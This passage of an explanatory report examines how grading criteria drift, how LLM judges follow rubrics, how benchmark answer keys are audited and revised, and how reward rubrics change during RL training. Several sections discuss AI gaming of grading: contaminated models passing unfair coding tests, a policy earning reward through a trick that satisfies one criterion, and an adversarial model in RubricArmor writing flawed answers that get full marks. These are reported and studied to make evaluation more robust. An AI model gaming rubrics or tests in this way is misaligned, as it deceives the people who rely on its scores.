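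An experiment could separate learning from influence by randomly assigning graders to three groups, all of which would first write criteria from the task alone. One group would then read model A's answers, another would read model B's, and the third would spend the same time rethinking its criteria without reading any answers. If reading helps graders discover what they wanted, the first two groups should end up with similar criteria. If the answers sway them, the criteria in each of those two groups should reflect the habits of the model it read. The third group would show how much criteria change when graders simply have more time to think.

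That would show where the changes come from, but not whether they are improvements. To test that, new graders would have to apply the early and late criteria to fresh answers without knowing which were which. The researchers would then compare the scores with something the criteria can't affect, such as whether a student who received the hint could solve the next equation. None of these studies did this. Szymanski and colleagues say that they did not test whether any group's criteria gave more reliable scores. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an automatic tool and found that EvalGen's checks caught 73% of bad product descriptions, while the other tool's caught 49%. But they were testing whether a person should help choose the criteria, not when the criteria should be chosen. Drift is a good reason to read some answers before settling the criteria, but it doesn't show that the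 last version is better than the first.

### Going back to the first script

Teachers have the same problem, and the two studies of criteria drift draw different lessons from how they handle it. Shankar and colleagues note that instructors often update a grading scheme as they discover common errors, then regrade earlier work. Szymanski and colleagues cite the advice to write the scheme before looking at any student's work, and they recommend that experts do the same with AI. A teacher can do both by writing a scheme first, revising it while grading, and then regrading from the first student's work.

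The last step matters because identical answers can get different grades if the standard changes partway through. Suppose two models each produce 50 answers to the tweet task. In each set, 20 answers contain only proper nouns, 20 contain mostly proper nouns and 10 contain few. A grader reads model A's answers first, requires every entity to be a proper noun, and passes 20, or 40%. The grader then relaxes the rule to "most" and passes 40 of model B's answers, or 80%. Model B appears twice as good, although the two sets are equally good. Regrading model A's answers under the new rule gives both models 80%.

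Some of Shankar and colleagues' participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another gave bad marks to answers that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Both approaches hold all the answers to the same standard, but in the second the grader no longer believes in that standard.

Regrading removes the effect of the order in which the grader read the answers, but not the answers' influence on the criteria. If model A's mistakes led the grader to accept "most", the grader will judge model B by that standard too. This matters less in a classroom, where every student's answers can influence the marking scheme and the teacher mainly wants to mark those answers fairly. But a benchmark score should also indicate how a model will do on other questions. Graders can protect the score by settling their criteria on a practice set that includes answers from every model, with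 the names hidden, and then marking answers that nobody has read.

### Fixed wording, unfixed grading

Even after graders have settled the wording of their criteria, a language model acting as judge may not follow it closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing criteria. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written rubrics, along with responses from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. Another model rewrote a criterion for each conversation to ask for the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewrites by hand. The judge, a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then marked the same response under both versions.

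A response that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's. In almost all the other pairs, it marked the response as failing both versions.

Some of those double failures may have been correct. Suppose the original criterion requires a response to name the drug's main side effect, and the reversed one requires it to name a side effect that the drug doesn't have. A response that mentions no side effects fails both. Only an exact negation, such as "does not name the main side effect", guarantees that every response passes one version. The flip rates may therefore understate how closely the judge followed the criteria.

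A second experiment largely avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and changing the response. For each criterion, a model wrote one response meant to meet it and another meant to break it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44%, and got them the wrong way round in 18%. Some responses may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked these by hand as well.

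More recent judges respond much better to the wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five of them a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether the behaviour was safe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have.

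But some verdicts also changed when the policy's meaning stayed the same. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, had three people confirm that each new version meant the same thing, and compared how often verdicts changed with how often they changed when an identical prompt was run again. For three of the four smaller judges, rewording added between 3.5 and 7.6 percentage points. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy added up to 9.1. Real changes to the policy had a much larger effect than cosmetic ones in the paper's figures, although Weng and colleagues describe the judges as reacting to both with comparable strength. The fifth and largest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than between two runs of an identical prompt, which disagreed 6.3% of the time.

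Judges can also loosen or tighten a criterion without anyone editing it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from models released this year. One criterion required a programmer to combine similar tests, and GPT-5.4 passed a response that had combined some and left others repetitive. This is much like the change from "all" to "most", except that the criterion's wording stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake, failing an answer for not calling a safety measure "necessary", which the criterion didn't require. These are selected errors, so they don't show how often this happens.

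*Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that how strictly answers were marked depended more on the rubric's content than on the choice of judge model. But freezing the rubric's text can't hold a standard steady if the judge barely responds to it, and correcting a flawed criterion may then leave the scores almost unchanged. Before any results come in, a team can test its judge on answers that clearly meet or break each criterion, and on exact negations of the criteria. Repeating those tests later can help show whether the judge has changed.

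## How often are benchmark answer keys changed after models have been scored?

Auditors have often found faults in at least a quarter of a benchmark's items, but maintainers don't always change the answer key in response. Sometimes they correct the key and rescore the models. In other cases, an outside auditor publishes a corrected copy, or a developer that no longer trusts the benchmark stops using it. The best-documented cases, most of them from 2026, include all three outcomes.

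### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, nearly all unpublished. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares this with a reference answer. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, warned users in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid but had people check them before it changed any scores.

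Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, or 42% in total. The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed, compared with 128 of the other 300. If a third of the problems really had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician could probably not have scored much above 67% on the old version.

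The changelog doesn't give scores before and after the repair. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. Some of the rise may come from Epoch's removal of 12 problems. A model that had solved 140 of the original 350 problems, but none of those 12, would go from 40% to 41.4% with no new correct answers. Any further rise would have to come from correct answers that didn't match the old key, or from problems that models could solve once Epoch had repaired the wording. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because the problems are private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of them.

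### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests written for the original human fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older set and keeping the sound ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

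OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, published on 23 February. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times, selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the human fix but not in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

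The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a model had already had trouble solving. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks, some of which may have tests that are too easy to pass, so the true share could be higher.

Unfair tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could recall parts of some task descriptions or human fixes, which suggests that it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning the software release that introduced that parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

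OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Its undated follow-up, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

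Those numbers leave the models' true performance very uncertain. If 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, a model with a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes may be good fixes that happened to satisfy an unfair test, while others may be incomplete fixes that passed only because the test was weak. Depending on how many broken tasks the model passed, its score on the sound ones could be from 70% to 100%. OpenAI did not publish repaired tests or new scores for either benchmark.

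### When all the models disagree with the key

A wrong reference answer is easier to notice when many models agree on a different one. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Yue and Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used such agreement to look for wrong answers in the key to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and Yue and Vance could not settle the other six. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63.

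One disputed question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase raises spending by as much as it lowers net exports.

The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions, but the method misses many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and the answers from all twelve models contradicted the original key in only 34 of those cases. If the method catches the same 40% of errors elsewhere, the 5,406 questions contain about 158 wrong keys, or 3%. That is well below the rate of more than 9% that Leech and colleagues cite for MMLU, perhaps because some counts include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.

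Correcting the 63 keys can't change the ranking of the twelve models, because they all gave the same answer to each of these questions and would all gain the same 61 points, or 1.1 percentage points. Only errors in the keys to questions the models answered differently can affect the ranking, and this method can't detect those errors.

### Corrections that reorder a leaderboard

BIRD tests whether a system can turn a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD. An AI agent checked each item by running its own queries on the database, and SQL experts made the final decisions. An earlier audit of the same questions had found errors in 32.3%. One question asks which special schools have the most pupils in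 grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten.

Jin and Zhu then measured how the errors affected the leaderboard. They drew 100 of 1,534 questions at random, corrected every error they found, and ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% of their original value, and systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. The CHESS system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first.

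Chance in drawing the small sample of 100 questions doesn't explain the reshuffle. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534 questions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was 0.32. However, the corrections changed some of the questions themselves, not only the answers. Researchers also use this part of BIRD to study their systems' errors, so some systems may have adapted to mistakes in the old key.

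The share of faulty items in a benchmark poorly predicts how much correcting them will change the ranking. Epoch changed 42% of FrontierMath and the ranking stayed broadly the same, whereas BIRD's errors, which affected about half of the items examined, had favoured some systems much more than others.

### Repairing the questions but not the judge

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 problems from maths olympiads. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem twice for *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a single reference answer or as depending on an image. Some tagged problems ask for a proof, although the reference answer may just be "Yes, proven". Others refer to an image that is missing from the dataset. When GPT-5 answered that it couldn't calculate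 a perimeter without the image, the judge marked it wrong. The 14.6% isn't comparable with Epoch's 42%, because the edits include fixes to mathematical formatting that don't affect the answer.

Ballon and colleagues also regraded five models' answers to the untagged problems, replacing the benchmark's own judge, Omni-Judge, with GPT-5 mini. This moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the two judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it failed to recognise when two expressions were equal.

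The dataset was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases, and in 11 of these the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which m² + n² is divisible by mn − 1. The reference answer lists four pairs but omits others, such as m = 9 and n = 2 (85 is divisible by 17). GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was told to treat the reference as correct. Ballon and colleagues had not systematically checked the reference answers, so the repaired benchmark probably still contains similar errors.

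### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Most audits cover one or two benchmarks that somebody already doubted. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covers 168, some from the announcements of five leading models and the rest from papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2025. An AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, tests and reference answers of 34,285 tasks. It found major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

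The rate of major faults ranged from 13.2% in maths and 14.1% in coding to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Maths problems usually have a numerical answer that a program can check, while safety tasks often need a rubric or a judge model. About half the faults in safety benchmarks were in the grading, while most of those in maths were in the wording of the question.

These rates depend on an AI auditor that makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed for 22 of its 89 tasks. Excluding four tasks with only simple fixes, the remaining 18 had 21 separate faults, and the auditor found 14 of them. Only 58% of the auditor's findings on this benchmark matched the maintainers' list, although some of the rest were genuine faults that the maintainers had missed. The test is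 only a rough guide to the accuracy of the 25.7% figure, because the auditor used an older version of Claude and could read records of models attempting the tasks, which it could not do in the large audit.

Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. If the auditor tends to find fault with difficult tasks, part of the rise could come from removing difficult tasks that were fair.

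### An index with nine versions in a year

Artificial Analysis, a private company that compares AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. A change to the index can affect a model's position even when no answer key has changed, because the company also chooses the benchmarks, their weights and the judges. The company's version history lists nine versions in 2026, or about one every five weeks. Five changed which benchmarks counted, and the other four changed only the graders, the scoring or the version of a benchmark.

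Changing the judge seems to have had little effect. On 6 August, the company gave three of the benchmarks a new judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated a fourth. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point, that the largest gain was 2.7 points, and that the same models stayed at the top. Earlier in the year, the company had to replace two judges because their provider had withdrawn them, so a team that wanted to freeze its judge might have been unable to.

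Replacing benchmarks has a much larger effect. According to VentureBeat, the January version lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 under a September version described by Artificial Analysis, a difference that could be mistaken for a decline in the model. None of the nine benchmarks in the August index remained unchanged in the late October version. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was one of the three that got a new judge in August. Artificial Analysis replaced it in October with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

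### The dispute in South Korea

One of these revisions came while South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT was running a competition to develop national AI models and was due to eliminate one of the last four teams in August 2026. The Artificial Analysis index counted for 25 of the 100 points, another benchmark for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026). The startup Motif came first on the index with 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. LG had led the benchmark part of the previous round.

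The next day, 김 (2026), in *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"*, reported suspicions that some of the teams had trained for the index. These teams had allegedly identified the kinds of question their models did badly on, then bought or built similar training data. Artificial Analysis replied that using benchmarks to find weaknesses was normal but that developers shouldn't optimise for the score alone. It also said it would regularly change its benchmarks, weights and scoring. It did not say whether it had found signs of such training, or what it would do about a model's score if it had.

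The ministry then eliminated Motif. On 27 August, Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company had objected and asked for the detailed scores and evaluation criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a final decision within 15 days. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index, which raised the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make gaming harder.

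The revision could be read as a reaction to the Korean affair, because it followed the public suspicions by three weeks, addressed the same kind of gaming, and probably came while the ministry was still considering Motif's objection. George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, denied any connection in an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. He said that the index had used private tests before, that their share had been growing, and that the company applied the same method to every model. The interview doesn't name anyone who alleged a connection, so he may have been answering a general suspicion rather than a specific charge.

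The revision can't have caused Motif's elimination, which came first and rested on the August version. Later revisions also fit Cameron's account of a continuing programme. The private share rose to 45% later in September, and EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) put it at 60% in the October version. But a plan made months earlier doesn't determine the release date. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided to release one immediately because leading models were improving quickly. By the company's own account, the timing depended partly on how well models were performing.

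That affected OpenAI as well as Motif. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 61, which placed it below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, the new version put GPT-6 Astra second. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis made the change to help OpenAI, but it made the change after scoring the models, and readers have only its word that it had already settled the details.

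### The record side by side

The table separates items that someone changed from items that an auditor only found to be faulty.

| Benchmark | Who and when | Share of items | How errors were found | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, June 2026 | 42% of 350 corrected or removed | AI-assisted review, then human review | Rose | Broadly similar |
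| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 16% of 500 found faulty | Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed | No rescoring published | No rescoring published |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, after February 2026 | About 30% of 731 found faulty | Automated filter, then AI agents and engineers | No rescoring published | No rescoring published |
| MMLU | Yue and Vance, December 2026 | 1.2% of 5,406 found wrong | Twelve models agreed against the key | Would rise 1.1 points for all twelve | Can't change among the twelve |
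| BIRD | Jin and Zhu, 2026 | 52.8% of 498 found faulty; 100 others checked and corrected where needed | AI agent and SQL experts | −7% to +31% of the original score | Up to nine places |
| Omni-MATH | Ballon and colleagues, January 2026 | 14.6% of 4,428 edited | A mathematician read every problem | Changed with the judge | A new judge changed the leader |
| 168 benchmarks | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 25.7% of 34,285 found to have major faults | AI agent | Up 9.9% and 9.6% on two benchmarks without the faulty tasks | Some changes |
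| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | 25% of the weight went to new benchmarks | Planned revision, released early | Not comparable between versions | GPT-6 Astra rose to second |

### Corrections, clarifications and changes of standard

Some of these changes are clearly corrections. Counting kindergarten as one of grades 1 to 12 was already a mistake when the item was written, and so was omitting pairs of numbers that solve the problem. Replacing the 63 wrong MMLU keys is also a correction, except for the question that had no fully correct option, which needs to be rewritten or removed.

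The faults in SWE-bench Verified are harder to classify because a maintainer could repair them in two ways. One is to add the name `get_annotation` to the bug report, which would clarify a requirement that the report left out. The other is to change the tests to accept any working fix, which would be a correction if the benchmark was meant only to test whether the bug was gone. Either repair would stop the tests from failing good fixes over an unstated requirement, but the first would still require a particular name.

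Maintainers' descriptions often mix the types. Epoch counts all 135 of its repaired problems as corrected. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis fixed errors and ambiguities in one benchmark's answer key but did not say how many of each. It also raised the time limit for grading scientific code from 60 to 300 seconds so that slow but correct programs would pass. That corrects a technical fault if the benchmark was meant to test only whether the code works, but it changes the standard if the benchmark was also meant to test speed.

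Most of the other changes in version 4.2 alter the grading standard. A model now earns credit for long office projects and no longer earns it for a set of science questions. Artificial Analysis says the best models had become too good at those questions for the scores to be informative, but doesn't claim that the questions were wrong.

Changing the number of reference answers can also change the standard. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 18 tasks from student modelling contests. They first compared models with one prize-winning paper per task, then with all the available prize-winning papers. In one task, ten of the eleven papers concluded that momentum matters in tennis, but the original reference paper was the exception. A model that agrees with that paper would have matched the old key but scores 0.09 against the full panel, while one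 that agrees with the majority scores 0.91. Wu and colleagues exclude such divided tasks from their headline ranking. Before publishing the leaderboard, they also corrected the reference answer to another task, where the models were right and the reference broke one of the problem's own constraints.

### Which audits looked for undeserved passes?

The MMLU study and the audit of SWE-bench Verified checked only items that models had failed, so fixing only the errors they found could push scores above their true level.

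The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The AI agents considered this the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). The two reviews differed more on this than on any other type of fault. Something missing is harder to notice than a good fix being rejected, so an audit that relies on AI agents may still undercount undeserved passes.

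Jin and Zhu's test on BIRD is the most balanced of these studies because they chose the questions at random and corrected every error they found. Some systems' scores fell, as one would expect if the old key had credited wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also asked their auditor to look for tests that accept wrong answers, but their overall rate doesn't show how common these are. Epoch repaired problems throughout FrontierMath, but its changelog doesn't show whether any model lost points. The grading repairs that Artificial Analysis describes mostly help models, by passing slow code or giving credit to agents that recover from a mistake. In August it reported a slight overall rise in scores.

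### What rate can these cases support?

None of these studies is a complete count of revisions. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they counted faulty tasks, not how often maintainers changed them. Their 25.7% is the best single estimate of how much needs repair in current benchmarks, since they didn't choose the 168 because of known problems. The other rates range from about 1% to more than 50%, but an average of them would mean little because they come from benchmarks that somebody had a reason to examine, and the auditors defined errors differently.

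The number of keys that maintainers changed is harder to estimate. Epoch published a new version of FrontierMath, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept the same 89 tasks as its predecessor but repaired their instructions and environments. The maintainers of Spider 2.0, another SQL benchmark, updated its reference queries in October 2025. These cases show that prominent benchmarks are revised, sometimes on a large scale, but they are not enough to estimate what fraction of benchmarks have been revised. The nine versions of the Intelligence Index give a rate over time, but only for one company, which revises its index unusually openly.

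Someone could calculate a rate by searching the public files of the same 168 benchmarks for changes made to the answer key after the first published score. This search would miss changes to private answer keys unless the maintainers announced them.

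## How are reward rubrics changed during training, and does it help?

Revising a rubric during training changes the model, unlike revising an answer key, because the rubric supplies the reward. Several research groups now deliberately revise rubrics this way, often using a second language model to write new criteria at every training step.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a rubric for advice about a drug offers ten points: three for naming the main side effect, two for giving the usual dose, and five for other good qualities. A judge model decides whether a rollout meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the ten points that the rollout earns. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting them costs points. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 when the rollout meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then:

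reward = (sum of all wₖvₖ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) both use this formula, although DR Tulu's judge can also give half credit.

The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

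Say that four rollouts earn 9, 7, 5 and 3 of the ten points. Their average score is 0.6, so training encourages the first two and discourages the others. Then someone notices that the first rollout is full of padding and adds a five-point penalty for it. The first rollout's score falls by 0.5, and the group's average falls to 0.475:

| Rollout | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
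|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.4 | −0.075 |
| Second | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.225 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.175 |

Training now encourages the third rollout, although the rollout itself is the same. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign.

If all four rollouts had been padded, each would have lost 0.5 and the advantages would have stayed the same. A criterion therefore affects training only when the rollouts differ on it. As a policy improves, there are more criteria that every rollout meets, and these no longer affect training. This is one of the main reasons researchers give for changing rubrics during training.

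### Criteria written from the rollouts they score

DR Tulu-8B is an open model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Shao and colleagues trained it with a method they call reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. According to their pseudocode, it works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write a first set of criteria, which stays in force throughout.
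2. At each training step, the policy produces several rollouts for a question.
3. The rubric-writing model, GPT-4.1, reads all of these rollouts and the existing criteria, then writes new criteria that reward strengths or penalise faults.
4. The new criteria join an "active" set.
5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the rollouts on both sets, and the algorithm updates the policy.
6. The program deletes active criteria on which all the rollouts scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores varied most.

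In step 5, the judge scores the same rollouts that GPT-4.1 read in step 3, so it applies new criteria to the outputs that prompted them, which is the opposite of freezing. On a benchmark, this would tend to distort the published score, but nobody publishes a training reward as a measure of quality. In training, the danger is that a bad criterion pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Reading the rollouts before writing new criteria reveals faults that nobody foresaw, as it does for people who revise their criteria while grading. Shao and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on a single request for a survey paper, using a rubric with only one criterion. Some rollouts included irrelevant Python code. With evolving rubrics, new criteria penalised the code and it became less common, although a rubric with one criterion is easy to improve on.

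Step 6 is riskier because it selects criteria that give the rollouts different scores, whether or not those scores distinguish good work from bad. A criterion that the judge applies erratically also produces varied scores, so it could be selected too. The permanent set limits the damage, since new criteria can outweigh the original ones but can't remove them.

Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics also scores rollouts on criteria drawn from them. It starts with human-written rubrics. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight extra criteria. These apply only to that step. The instructions require every new criterion to be based on one of the responses, so OnlineRubrics, like Attune, is unlikely to include a criterion for something that all the responses lack.

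Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a proof that the error in a training update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that everything in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover bad additions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, suggests that bad criteria can do much more harm than missing ones. It cites results in which reversing the rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving rubrics incomplete lowered scores gradually.

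*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, replacing only criteria on which every current rollout gets full marks. Those criteria don't affect the current advantages, so the current update loses nothing useful when they are replaced. A model writes the replacements based on differences between the rollouts, and the judge scores the same rollouts again. RARE keeps criteria that every rollout fails, because they may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet, whereas DR Tulu's rule would delete them from its active set.

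### Criteria settled before the rollouts

A rubric can also change during training without depending on the rollouts it is about to score. In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a rubric generator writes several rubrics for each prompt without seeing the policy's answers, and the policy's reward is its average score across those rubrics. The generator is also trained, and is rewarded for writing rubrics that spread out the rollouts' scores, cover different qualities, resemble a reference rubric and help the policy improve its answers. The criteria are therefore fixed before the current rollouts are graded, but earlier rollouts influence them through the generator's training.

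*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of the whole training run. One language model analyses each rollout, and another summarises the batch and searches the record for similar problems and earlier edits. The system can then add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. By default, this happens in the background while the judge scores the current rollouts with the existing rubric, so the new version applies only to later rollouts.

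*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that makes all its changes to a rubric before training. An attacking model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but is seriously flawed. For example, a response that names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia would pass a rubric that checks only the name. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third repairs the rubric, and the system checks that the bad response no longer gets full marks. The rubric is final after at most seven rounds. RubricArmor uses concrete outputs to improve the rubric, much as graders practise on sample answers, but the outputs come from the attacking model rather than the policy being trained.

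In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep every criterion as written but ignore a random selection of them at each step, usually about 30% or 50%. They use the same selection for all rollouts of a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. The selection depends only on the prompt and the step number, so the rollouts can't influence it.

Leaving out criteria at random doesn't change which rollouts training favours on average, but it makes a lead that depends on few criteria less reliable. Suppose one rollout is 0.3 ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 0.3 ahead because of six criteria worth 0.05 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 0.15 before rescaling, but the standard deviation is 0.15 for the first rollout and about 0.06 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much noisier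 reward than a response that is better in many ways.

The systems differ in how often they make changes and in whether new criteria apply to the rollouts that prompted them:

| System | What changes | How often | New criteria score the rollouts that prompted them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Active criteria, alongside a permanent set | Every step | Yes |
| OnlineRubrics | About eight extra criteria per prompt | Every step | Yes |
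| RARE | Criteria that every rollout fully meets | Whenever a prompt's rollouts all get full marks on one | Yes |
| EvoRubrics | The model that writes the rubrics | Every step | No |
| AMARIS | A shared rubric, or one for each prompt | Every step, or when the prompt comes up again | Not by default |
| RubricArmor | The whole rubric | Up to seven rounds before training | No |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count | Every step | There are no new criteria |

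RARE also has a version with a shared rubric, which it revises periodically and applies from the next step.

Few of these changes are strictly corrections. AMARIS raises the standard by design when it detects that the policy has mastered the easier requirements. Other changes look more like clarifications. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the rubric for a maths problem began as a checklist focused on the result and later named the equations a solution should contain. Between steps 50 and 700, the share of criteria that were only labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that specified concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The criteria became more specific, but these figures don't measure whether they became better at identifying good answers.

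### Do changing rubrics beat fixed ones?

Changing rubrics generally helps in tests by the methods' developers, but the gains are often small. When Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu without evolving criteria, its average score on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. By comparison, reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The initial rubric's quality mattered too. In a separate test with fixed rubrics, the average was 56.7 with criteria based on a web search and 55.6 with criteria a model wrote from memory.

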